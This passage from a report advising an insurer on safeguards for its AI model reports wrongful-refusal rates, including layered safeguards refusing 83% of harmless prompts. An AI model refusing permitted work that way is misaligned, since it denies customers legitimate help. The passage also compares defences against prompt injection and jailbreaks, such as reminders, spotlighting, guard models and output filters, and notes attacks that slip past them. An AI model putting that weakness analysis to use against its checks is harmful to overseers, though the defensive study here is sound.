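|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% / 21.7% | 74.3% / 47.7% | 9.6% / 8.0% |
| Reminder only | 23.3% / 8.0% | 60.3% / 16.3% | 10.8% / 22.8% |
| Spotlighting only | 20.3% / 7.0% | 56.7% / 31.3% | 12.4% / 13.6% |
| Both, plus answer check | 9.7% / 4.0% | 45.0% / 11.7% | 19.6% / 25.6% |

The reminder and spotlighting look equally good for Llama with fixed prompts, but spotlighting fails about twice as often as the reminder with ten attempts, so the fixed test doesn't show which is better. The harmless questions were written to look harmful, so ordinary customers would get fewer wrongful refusals than the test found.

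The answer check seems worthwhile. With the two prompt changes alone, Qwen's fixed-prompt rate was 18.3%, and adding the check lowered it to 9.7%. The check caused only 16 of Qwen's 49 wrongful refusals and 4 of Llama's 64. An earlier design applied the defences only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful prompts safe, and these produced 73% of the successful attacks, so the insurer should check every answer.

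*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) is less favourable. It found that, at the same rate of wrongful refusals, adding answer review to a well-tuned question filter helped little. But it reviewed only selected answers, and it counted the answers the model delivered without measuring whether they were harmful.

A separate guard model doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement, but answers are harder to judge than questions. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports results for guards of the same size on three tests. On the one with the largest gap, they scored 95.9 out of 100 for questions and 71.9 for answers. Guard models also usually need their own graphics processors and add between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn, according to figures quoted in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026).

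Fixed rules work best for secrets with a known form. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an output filter alone stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks. The insurer could use such a filter to block claim numbers.

### Combining safeguards and human review

If two filters each miss 10% of harmful answers, it is tempting to multiply the rates and expect the pair to miss 1%. That works only if their mistakes are unrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

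missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With ρ = 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%, more than five times the hoped-for rate.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on an old open model. A guard model cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, and five of the others had no clear effect. A different attack got past the same guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the computation. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% expected from their separate rates. The insurer should therefore test the system as a whole and remove any safeguard that adds refusals without stopping attacks.

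Combining safeguards can still be worthwhile when they do different things. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of a topic, made models trained on filtered data more resistant to prompts containing several worked examples of dangerous answers.

Human review is the most expensive addition, so the insurer should use it where a mistake would do the most harm. Letters that refuse a claim or mention an injury could require an employee's approval. For the rest, staff could read the blocked answers and a random sample of the delivered ones. If the assistant gives 2,000 answers a day and the filter blocks 2%, reading those 40 at two minutes each takes 80 minutes. Blocked answers are worth reading because some blocks may be unnecessary, as the human check in the Jev study found. A random sample of 40 delivered answers would rarely catch a leak that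 happens once in 1,000, so it can't replace the planned tests.

### Records and legal duties

To repeat a test or explain a failure, the insurer needs these records:

- the version and fingerprint of each training set and document index, with a reason for each removal
- the model version, random seeds, training settings and instructions
- the test questions, the results (including failed versions) and the name of whoever approved the release
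- for each answer in use, the user's role, the keys of the retrieved chunks, the filter's verdict and any later correction

These logs need the same label as the documents they quote, and a deletion date.

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements for data quality, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity to "high-risk" systems. Their training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications among the high-risk uses. The Act also lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home insurance. A tool that ranks applicants for claims jobs is therefore high-risk, but a chatbot that explains home insurance probably isn't.

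The European Union postponed these duties in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A private company's system that is already in use by then must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

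Since February 2025 the Act has banned harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, which gives the insurer another reason to remove chats that pressure customers who are in financial difficulty. Companies must also take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI. Data protection law covers personal details in training chats, prompts and logs, whether or not the system is high-risk.

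In the United States, the NIST guides on labelling data are voluntary drafts. In May 2025, the cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners issued voluntary advice on AI data security, which recommends tracking where data came from, checking it for tampering and controlling access. An insurer that keeps source records, file fingerprints and access lists already does much of this.
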